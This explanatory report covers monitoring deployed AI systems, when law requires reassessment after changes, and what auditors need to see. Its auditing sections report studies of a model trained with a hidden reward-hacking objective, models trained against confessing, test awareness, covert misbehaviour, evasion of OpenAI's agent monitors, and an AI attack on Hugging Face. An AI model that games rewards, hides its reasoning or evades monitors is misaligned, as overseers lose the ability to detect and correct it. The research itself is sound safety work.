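| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 39 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 | 390 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 | 3,900 |

Detecting the rise in the last row would take about two years of full-time work for each date, but at a job site with a million applications a day, that rise would mean 100 extra failures daily. An automatic judge is cheaper, but its mistakes increase the number of answers required. If it wrongly marks 1% of good answers as failures, detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% takes about 3,900 answers per date instead of 2,300.

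The company needs fewer applications if it uses the same ones on both dates and compares the results one by one. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which counts only the cases where the outcome changed. In the easiest case to detect, every application that failed in June fails again in December, and another 1% of applications also fail. If the tool had not changed, six changed outcomes would all go in the same direction only 3% of the time (2 × (1/2)<sup>6</sup>). The company needs about 790 applications for an 80% chance of seeing at least six new failures. The reduction is much smaller if many results vary at random from run to run.

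### The faults that Anthropic's tests missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in how the company served its models. They lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025, although the models' weights had not changed. From 5 August, one fault sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

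A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. Engineers had worked around a related problem in December 2024. In August they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper fault.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations and had tried changes on small groups of users first, but it admits that its evaluations did not capture the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A fault that affects few requests is also hard to detect statistically. If a system normally fails 1% of the time, but 50% of the time when a request is misrouted, then misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the overall failure rate only to 1.4%. Detecting that rise takes about 12,000 scored answers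 on each of the two dates being compared, whereas about 120 are enough if 16% of requests are misrouted.

An outside tester might have missed the fault by testing through a service where it was rare. The misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and affected less than 0.0004% on Google's. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

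Anthropic learned of the fault from complaints. These began in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish them from the usual ones, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. It corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. It has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the systems that customers use.

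Complaints about Claude Code began again in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in its products and reports that the programming interface was unaffected. One change, which the developer Willison (2026) singled out, was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away. A bug cleared it at every turn instead, which made Claude seem forgetful. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the changes reached different users at different times, so their complaints didn't match. Because the faults were in the products, a client who sent test prompts directly to the model would have found nothing wrong. The delivery company should therefore send its fixed prompts through the whole hiring tool, with the vendor's text extractor and instructions in place.

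### Monitoring the tool in use

Live monitoring covers the inputs that a fixed set of prompts leaves out. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, the American standards agency, surveys current practice through three workshops and a review of 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works, whether the service is stable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance, and effects on society. Workshop participants agreed that monitoring is needed but said they lacked trusted methods and often did not know what to measure.

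The delivery company could begin by monitoring the applications it receives. It can see immediately if the share from mechanics rises, even without knowing whether any ranking was right. It can then test the tool on mechanics before the failures accumulate.

Each week, a recruiter could look for failures by grading 50 randomly chosen applications before seeing how the tool ranked them. The sample has to include applications that the tool ranked low, since nobody would otherwise read them. At this pace, the company could detect a jump in the failure rate from 1% to 10% after two weeks, but it would need 46 weeks to detect a rise from 1% to 2%.

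Monitoring for fairness is limited by the same shortage of data. Vadlamani and colleagues propose that auditors continuously estimate the risk that a system is breaking a set limit, and state how uncertain the estimate is. The auditor's earlier four-fifths ratio of 0.75, based on three months of shortlists, has a 95% interval of about 0.62 to 0.91, so the true ratio could be above or below the 0.8 limit. With one month of data the interval would be 0.54 to 1.05, and the company could easily mistake an ordinary monthly fluctuation for a change in the tool.

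Complaints are easy to collect and can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. But people don't report a problem if reporting is too much trouble or they don't know they can, and a rejected applicant may not know that a tool ranked them. Rao and colleagues quote a participant who expected pop-up surveys to attract answers mainly from unhappy users. A rise in complaints could mean that the tool got worse, or just that the company made its complaints form easier to find.

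Outcome data would be better evidence, but the company must wait months to learn whether a new driver is reliable. By then, the vendor may have changed the tool several times. Rao and colleagues list missing and delayed correct answers among the main barriers to monitoring.

Incident databases pool reports from many organisations, so the vendor could learn about a trick that applicants had already used elsewhere. Workshop participants complained that the databases depend heavily on news coverage, and each has its own criteria for inclusion. They also record failures but not how many times people used the system, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. A small disadvantage spread over thousands of applicants may never appear as an incident.

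### Privacy and divided records

Detailed monitoring requires someone to read what users send, which can include personal information such as the name, address and work history in a CV. During the 2025 faults, Anthropic's privacy rules limited its engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce. Contracts with business customers can also prevent a provider from sharing logs. A company can publish totals instead, but these may not show the individual cases that an investigator needs.

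The organisations involved also hold different parts of the record. The laboratory knows when it changed a filter, the vendor knows when it reworded the instructions, and the delivery company knows whom its recruiters shortlisted. Participants in NIST's workshops repeatedly asked who should monitor a system and who should fix any problems found, but they did not agree. The law assigns some of these responsibilities for certain high-risk uses.

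If the share of women on the shortlists falls in November, the delivery company needs to know when the other two organisations made changes so that it can look for a cause. Even with those dates, the cause may not be obvious. When complaints about Claude jumped on 29 August 2025, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the load-balancing change it had made that day, although it held both records.

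## When does the law require a changed system to be assessed again?

Suppose the delivery company's fixed prompts show that the hiring tool changed in November. Whether the law requires anyone to assess the tool again depends on the trigger lawmakers chose. They can require a new assessment on a schedule, such as every January, or after an event, such as a major redesign. A regulator can also approve a plan for future changes and require a new assessment only if the developer departs from that plan.

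| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A date | Slow drift, unreported changes and new surroundings, if they last until the assessment | Faults that come and go between assessments |
| An event | Large, deliberate changes, before they reach users | Changes that nobody notices or reports, and many small ones that add up |
| Departure from a plan | Unplanned changes, and planned ones that fail the agreed tests | Harm that the agreed tests don't measure |

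Fixed audit dates are easy to enforce because nobody has to agree on what counts as a change. New York City, for example, requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. But with yearly audits, a harmful change made on a random day will go unaudited for six months on average, and a tool that changes every 24 days will change about 15 times between audits.

An event trigger can force a new assessment before a new version reaches anyone. Facchini called for new audits after model changes. A trigger only works if someone notices the event and admits that it was big enough to count. A plan that lists the permitted changes beforehand avoids arguments about whether a change was big enough, but the developer has to foresee the changes and the regulator has to judge the tests before there are any results.

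### A hospital alarm with an approved plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. A manufacturer must normally make a new submission to the agency before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has also let the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device, so that the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan should contain for devices that use AI.

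In an invented example, a manufacturer sells an alarm for general hospital wards. It monitors adult patients' pulse, breathing, blood pressure and oxygen level, and alerts a nurse when a patient is likely to deteriorate. The first part of the plan describes the modifications. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that states whether software or people will make them, how often, and whether every copy will change in the same way. The manufacturer says it will retrain the alarm once a year on new records of adult ward patients, using the same four measurements, and send the same update to every hospital.

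The second part is the modification protocol, which covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It must set the pass marks in advance. For the alarm, the test uses 400 deteriorations at three hospitals that supplied none of the training data. A new version must catch at least 80% of them, including at least 75% of those in patients aged over 75, and raise no more than ten false alarms per 100 patient-days.

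The third part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how the protocol deals with those risks. One risk is that the alarm's alerts will distort the data it later trains on. If nurses respond to an alert and the patient recovers, the record will contain worrying measurements but no deterioration. An alarm that trains on many such records could learn to ignore the warning signs, so the manufacturer plans to mark the record of every patient whom staff treated after an alert.

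In March the manufacturer retrains the alarm. The new version catches 336 of the 400 deteriorations (84%) and meets the other two criteria. The manufacturer records the change, updates the label and releases the new version without a new submission. If the new version had caught only 312 (78%), the manufacturer could not have released it under the plan and would have had to keep the old version in service.

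In June a hospital asks for a version for its children's ward. Healthy small children have a faster pulse and breathing rate than adults, so the manufacturer retrains the alarm on children's records, and it catches 90% of deteriorations in a test. This is better than in March, but the manufacturer still needs a new submission because the FDA authorised the alarm for adults. A plan could have included a version for a group within the original population, such as adults with kidney disease. The FDA believes it is usually too hard to judge in advance whether a device will remain safe for uses beyond those it has authorised.

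The FDA generally treats a device that departs from its plan as "adulterated and misbranded" and can go to court to seize it or stop its sale. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) confirms that changes outside the plan still require a new submission.

The arrangement depends heavily on the quality of the protocol. A version that caught 322 of the 400 deteriorations (80.5%) would pass, although the 95% interval for its true rate would run from about 77% to 84%. The FDA could demand a larger test when it reviews the plan, but it does not intend to review each permitted update later. A plan also covers only what the manufacturer does. If the hospital switched on the adult alarm in the children's ward, the manufacturer would not have departed from its plan, and the plan would not protect the children.

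### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act mainly uses events to trigger reassessment. It calls the company that puts a system on the market under its own name the "provider" (the vendor in the hiring example) and an organisation that uses the system the "deployer" (the delivery company). Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must undergo a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements, including those for risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. After a "substantial modification", the Act treats the system as new and requires another assessment.

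Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a change to a system already on the market is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. The Act expressly exempts systems that continue to learn, if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. The hospital alarm would therefore be treated much as it was in the United States. The March retraining would be exempt if the first assessment had covered it, and the children's version would need a new assessment because its purpose had changed.

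The main difference is who approves the list of foreseen changes. Providers of hiring tools and most other stand-alone high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Among stand-alone systems, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, may require an outside assessor. A product such as a medical device follows the procedure in its own safety law, which often involves a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a government to assess products. The hiring vendor could therefore approve its own list of future changes, while the alarm's manufacturer would need a notified body to approve its list.

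Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment. The vendor might list "replacement of the language model with a later version" as a foreseen change and argue that it never needs to reassess the tool after a replacement, even one that reorders every shortlist. That argument should fail if the vendor had not assessed what such a replacement could do, because a foreseen change must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. But an authority would have to read the vendor's file to learn whether it had done so.

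Schnurr also describes a retailer that buys a tool for screening job applicants and starts using it to choose employees for promotion. The retailer gives it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes are likely to be substantial. Schnurr is less sure about extending the tool to every job the retailer advertises, retraining it on the last twelve months of applications, or lowering the cut-off for the shortlist on the vendor's own settings page. Each could change who gets hired. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on which changes count as substantial.

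### Monitoring between assessments

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI systems. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital in which one system rates patients' risk before surgery and a second uses the rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. An update to the first system can make the second perform worse, even if the second has not been changed.

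Suppose the ward alarm catches 90% of deteriorations in patients the surgical tool rates high-risk, for whom it uses a sensitive setting, and 70% in the rest. If 60 of every 100 deteriorations occur in high-risk patients, the alarm catches 54 + 28 = 82. The surgical tool's maker then releases an update, covered by its own plan, that gives fewer patients a high rating. Now only 40 of the 100 deteriorations occur in that group, and the alarm catches 36 + 42 = 78, which is below its pass mark. If each product is judged separately, neither company has made a substantial modification. Monitoring could reveal the drop, but only if someone compares the alarm's results before and after an update to another company's software.

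Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a hiring tool that discriminates could qualify. For medical devices, the Act requires reports only of these rights breaches, because device law already covers deaths and injuries. A report can prompt an authority to look at the system again, but only after the harm has happened.

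### What applies in December 2026

Most of these duties have no practical effect yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "digital omnibus" on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices, according to the National Law Review. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

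The omnibus postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of their providers and deployers. It did not postpone the articles on reassessment, post-market monitoring and incident reporting, which formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But those articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules for identifying such systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the articles appear to bind nobody until then. The European Commission's deadline for guidance on monitoring plans, 2 September 2027, is consistent with that reading.

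| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| FDA submission for significant changes outside a plan | In force |
| EU requirements for high-risk hiring tools | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act requirements for AI in medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028; existing device law applies |
| EU reassessment, monitoring and incident reports for high-risk systems | Formally in force, but with no systems to cover yet |
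| EU duties for general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 |

The Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) adds that national market surveillance authorities gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but that each authority can use these powers only once its government has set it up.

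Systems already on sale are exempt for longer. If the vendor lawfully sells one copy of its hiring tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The delivery company could therefore still be using a tool in 2031 that has never had a conformity assessment, provided the vendor has not significantly changed the design.

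### New versions of general-purpose models

The laboratory that supplies the hiring tool's language model has separate duties under the AI Act because its model is "general-purpose", meaning that people can use it for many tasks. It must keep the model's technical documentation up to date. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, the laboratory must also test and red-team it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These rules are already in use. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

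The Act does not specify how often a laboratory must repeat its evaluations. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to update their risk report when they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold, for example because further training or new tools have changed what the model can do. They also agree to update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed.

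Anyone who modifies someone else's model can become its legal provider. Under the rough threshold in the Commission's guidelines, the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of how much the model's behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code misaligned it with only a tiny fraction of the original computing power. A hiring vendor that fine-tunes a model on old shortlists would fall far below the threshold, however much the model's behaviour changed. Its duties would come from selling a high-risk hiring tool, once the rules for such tools apply.

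California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks in the report and state how far outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risks are broadly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

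SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to explain, in a published safety framework, how they decide whether a modification is big enough to require a new report. Each company therefore writes its own rule, though outsiders can criticise it and check whether the company follows it. When Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 with a new filter and unchanged weights, the need for a new report could have depended on whether Anthropic's rule covered filters. The law also requires only disclosure and does not require a system to pass an assessment. An update that reordered every shortlist in California would fall far outside the law's definition of catastrophe.

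### A silent update, an edited instruction and a growing memory

Suppose the hospital also rents a tool that reads nurses' notes and flags patients who seem to be getting worse. The vendor built it on a laboratory's language model, and the laboratory later replaces that model without telling anyone. Under the AI Act's high-risk rules, the replacement could be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not cover it and the new model made the tool less accurate. The vendor would then have a new, unassessed system on the market without knowing it.

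Once those rules apply, the vendor and the laboratory must have a written agreement on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. The omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Schnurr notes that the Act barely addresses how companies should notify each other of modifications, so the vendor should ask for advance notice in the contract and send its own test prompts every day in case no notice comes. American rules are stricter about the result, since the FDA counts it as a deviation when a manufacturer cannot follow its plan. The maker of an alarm would be unwise to build it on a rented model that can change overnight.

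In the hiring example, a manager at the delivery company might add a sentence to the tool's instructions: "Prefer applicants who live within five miles of the depot." No code or weights change, but the sentence could lower the share of applicants from some ethnic groups who reach the shortlist. If the change is substantial, the AI Act makes the delivery company the provider of the modified tool, with all of a provider's duties, even if the manager thought she was only adjusting a setting. The vendor stops being its provider but must normally hand over documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing.

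The vendor can prevent this by anticipating the edit. It could offer a setting for distance, test the tool at one, five and twenty miles, and include that range in the first assessment. An open text box is much harder to assess in advance. The problem is worse with a general-purpose assistant that the company bought for all its staff, because there is no assessed hiring purpose to compare the new use with. Recruiters may gradually start using it to compare candidates without anyone ever deciding to use it for hiring, and Schnurr thinks it is unclear when the company would then become the provider of a high-risk system.

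The event trigger is least suited to an agent that accumulates memory. Each note the agent saves is too small to count as a modification, and nobody at the company wrote it. Yet Shao and colleagues found that together the notes can greatly weaken an agent's refusals. The exemption for systems that continue to learn might cover such an agent, but the provider would have to predict the effect of the notes, which depends on what users ask for.

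A plan could set limits on the result instead of trying to predict the notes. The FDA suggests that manufacturers define boundaries for automatic updates and explain which local conditions justify a local change. For the hiring agent, the vendor could test each depot's copy after every 100 shortlists and erase the copy's recent notes if it failed. Even that might be too slow, since the customer-service agent in Shao's simulation became unsafe within ten conversations. As a backstop, Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification. He says regulators should weigh this against the extra cost of compliance.

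### Do reassessments discourage repairs?

Schnurr warns that if regulators interpret "substantial modification" too broadly, companies will avoid improving their systems for fear of a new round of compliance work. His paper is part of a series by the Centre on Regulation in Europe that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in how the term is interpreted. He argues from incentives and does not count how many repairs companies have abandoned. But the incentive is real, especially for systems sold before the new deadlines. A vendor that finds a bias in its old hiring tool may have to choose between leaving the bias in place and making a design change that brings the whole tool under the high-risk rules.

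Delay also does harm when the company wants to make the repair. Suppose a fault causes the hospital alarm to miss ten deteriorations a month, and a new assessment takes three months. The alarm will miss 30 deteriorations while the company waits for the assessment.

But repairs can also cause harm, as Anthropic found when it removed a workaround in August 2025. Suppose one in ten repairs to the alarm introduces a new fault that causes 50 missed deteriorations a month. If nobody notices the fault for six months, releasing a repair without an assessment causes 0.1 × 50 × 6 = 30 missed deteriorations on average, as many as waiting for the assessment. If monitoring reveals the fault within a month, the average is at most five. The case for releasing repairs quickly therefore depends on how soon the company would notice a bad one, and a company with poor monitoring has a weak claim to an exemption.

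Under the EU's general guide to product rules, which Schnurr cites, a manufacturer doesn't have to redo tests on aspects of a product that a modification leaves unaffected. This works well for simple products, such as a kettle with a new handle, but nobody can tell which aspects of a language model a change has left unaffected without running the tests. It makes sense to run the full set of automatic tests after every change, since they cost little to run, and to reserve the slow outside review for changes that add a use or an ability, or that fail a test.

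Regulators can also approve some kinds of repair in advance. If monitoring shows that the alarm is missing too many patients, its plan might let the manufacturer make it more sensitive at once, provided it stays within the agreed limit of ten false alarms per 100 patient-days. The manufacturer would have to go back to the FDA to exceed that limit, beyond which nurses may start to ignore the alarm.

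## Who should audit, and what must auditors be allowed to see?

Under the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, the vendor of the hiring tool will be able to assess its own tool, so the delivery company may want an outside auditor as well. How much the auditor can find out depends on what the vendor and the laboratory show her. Who pays her and who can edit her report will also affect how much other people trust her findings.

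### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs and sees only the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the whole model, including its weights and activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), and retrain a copy. "Outside-the-box" access covers records of how people built and use the system. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal led by Miles Brundage, would add staff interviews and records of the company's decisions.

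| Access | What the auditor of the hiring tool could do | What she still could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Upload matched CVs and compare their ranks | Whether a low rank came from the model, the instructions or the text extractor |
| Some internal numbers | See how close the model came to giving a different score | How it arrived at the score |
| All internal workings | Use the weights to search for inputs that cause failures | Why the model learned to behave this way |
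| Training data and records | Check whether the old shortlists used for training favoured men | Whether staff follow the written procedures |
| Staff and procedures | Ask who approved the last change and who reads complaints | Anything the staff don't know or won't tell her |

An auditor can have access to the records or the weights without having access to both. The vendor cannot grant both, because it rents its language model from the laboratory. The auditor would need the laboratory's consent to see the model's internal workings.

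### Why outputs may not be enough

An auditor who can only send inputs has to guess which ones will cause a failure. Few would have thought to ask Dubiński's poisoned-recipe model for something to cook on a fishing trip. An auditor who has the weights can calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change in each part of the input would change the chance of a failure. She can then change the input in the direction that most raises that chance, and repeat. This is easiest with images. Text can only change by whole tokens, so the auditor has to approximate.

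Casper and colleagues note that attackers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running a white-box search on a model with public weights. They then reused the results on the commercial models. Denying auditors access to a model's weights therefore does not stop attackers from benefiting from white-box methods.

An auditor with the weights can retrain a copy of the model on a few harmful examples. If a dangerous ability quickly comes back, the developer had only suppressed it, and a thief or a paying customer with fine-tuning access might restore it too. The auditor can also study the parts of a system separately. Suppose a hiring tool would mark down older applicants if a filter didn't remove their dates of birth. An auditor who saw only the tool's outputs would think it was fair, and couldn't warn the company that it depends on a single filter.

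Casper and colleagues also describe a model that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. An auditor who sees only outputs can collect conversations in which the model didn't do this. An auditor with access to the activations can train a classifier to predict from them whether a user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information. This is better evidence than harmless conversations, though a stronger classifier might still succeed.

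In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but it is reasonable for some questions. For example, the auditor who applied the four-fifths rule needed three months of shortlists but didn't need the model's weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the best case for black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit. Testing outputs gives direct evidence about the system being audited, works on any kind of model and carries less risk of leaks. This is compatible with Casper's argument, since the minimum may not be enough. The delivery company can learn from outputs whether women reach its shortlists, but it is much less likely to learn whether a model is concealing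 something.

### Four teams and a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Anthropic tested this in 2025. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, an automatic scorer that stands in for human ratings. The researchers taught a model about flaws in such scorers and trained it to exploit some of them. The model ended up writing answers to match what it had been taught would score highly, even when this made them worse. For example, it added chocolate to recipes that didn't need it.

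Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send inputs and read outputs, and it failed to find the objective.

The result supports Casper's argument only weakly, because it comes from one model and four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the outputs-only team. The three successful teams had the weights and the data, so the result can't show which kind of access mattered more. Their methods included searching the training data, which contained documents about the flaws the model had learned to exploit. A fault that developed by accident might leave no such documents.

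AuditBench used a larger sample, 56 altered models, and found less benefit from white-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their automated investigator five tools that read or changed a model's activations. The average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their flaw from documents and received the milder training against confessing. It stayed at about 34% on models that had learned from conversations. One tool, which pushes the activations towards honesty, cut the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%.

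Sometimes a tool produced useful evidence, but the investigator ignored it, mistook noise for a signal, or failed to turn the evidence into a guess. A human expert might do better with the same tools. The tool that reached 58.0% didn't need access to the model's activations, but it did need to send the model raw text without the formatting that marks who is speaking, which ordinary chat products don't allow. An auditor negotiating for "black-box access" should therefore ask exactly which inputs she may send.

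### How far to trust a reading of the model's internal activity

Internal tools can detect things that a model does not write down. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. In 0.8% of cases, the model wrote that it might be in a test, while tools that read its activations found signs of unwritten suspicion in 6.5%. In another Anthropic analysis, a tool that translates activations into sentences found such signs in 16% of cases. It is hard to tell how many of these readings are right, because nobody has an independent record of what a model was "thinking".

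Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts that people can interpret. This has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has shifted towards work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text is going better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

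Auditors who rely on what a model writes may see less of its reasoning with each generation. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

For now, an auditor can use a reading of a model's internal activity as a lead to test. If a reading suggests that the hiring model represents an applicant's sex, the auditor can change the name on the CV and see whether the applicant's rank changes. A reading that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because the tool may have missed something.

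Apollo Research also wants outside evaluators to be able to edit a model's reasoning. When it removed remarks about being tested from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, the model's rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Ordinary customers cannot run that experiment. Apollo proposes that if a company's own evaluators used some form of access, outside evaluators should get the equivalent unless the company can show that they don't need it. This rule is practical because it doesn't require a regulator to know which technique will matter next year. However, it would give outside evaluators little access at a company whose own evaluators look only at outputs.

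### Auditing the company as well as the model

An auditor can be right about a model and still mislead people about the company that made it. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an abstraction error, because the auditor has treated one part as the whole. A company usually has many models, including research versions, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit of the public product can find strong safeguards while the company also runs a riskier system. Good filters are also of little use if thieves can copy the weights from a poorly guarded server and run the model without the filters. At least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

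Under the proposal, auditors would therefore examine a company's models, computing hardware and decision-making. The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how sure an auditor can be of her conclusions. The levels don't measure safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's precautions are terrible. The proposal's cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time and cost | Typical access | What the auditor still has to assume |
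|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | That most of what the company tells her is true |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internal workings, safety records, and interviews in several departments | That the parts she sampled are typical, and that nobody is deceiving her |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, and any member of staff | That the monitoring equipment works and nobody has tampered with the hardware |
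| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat |

A level 1 auditor might report that in three weeks she found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, she would repeat some of the company's own tests, compare its decisions with its written rules, and check that the model she examined is the one customers get. Level 4 borrows from arms control and is meant for rival countries that need to verify each other's promises.

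The proposal recommends level 1 for all general-purpose systems within about a year of the leading edge, and level 2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026 it projected that level 2 would become feasible by the middle of that year. With heavy investment, level 3 would follow perhaps in early 2027 and level 4 perhaps in late 2027. A small vendor of hiring tools could not afford even level 1, so the delivery company has to rely on audits of the laboratory for much of what its tool is built on.

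Company-wide audits are harder to check than model tests. Two auditors can run the same prompts and compare results, but they may draw different conclusions about a company's culture from the same interviews. Auditors also have little experience to draw on. The proposal's survey of outside assessments up to December 2025 found none that explicitly covered safety culture at a leading AI company.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an early step in this direction. The participating companies gave METR their most capable internal models and non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies rather than particular products, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than at each release. The companies decided which of their non-public information could appear in the public report.

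### Before the model is finished

In 2026, autonomous AI systems from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that details of the attack shook the AI field and drew public attention to the risk of catastrophe. The behaviour appeared during development, well before outsiders had a finished model to test.

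Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the incident. Companies often use a model internally long before they release it, and much of the risk depends on the procedures around it, such as whether monitors cover every use. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for three days, and could read the model's reasoning on two of them.

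The point about timing is hard to dispute, since nobody can prevent an attack by testing a model that doesn't exist yet. But an evaluator inside OpenAI might not have prevented this one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and wrote new tests. An outsider who ran the old tests earlier would have missed those failures too, and would have had to watch the model in use to help.

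A trial of OpenAI's monitoring is better evidence for giving auditors internal access. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, tested the monitoring for three weeks with deep access. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitors. They also learned that, when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. They could not have discovered this by prompting a finished model. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models.

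### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer's premises and systems under agreed terms. On September 12, 2026, after Anthropic had promised such a programme, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, OpenAI named four organisations for a pilot.

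Apollo Research has the broadest task. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and will set its own priorities there. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), thinks this looks a lot like contract work.
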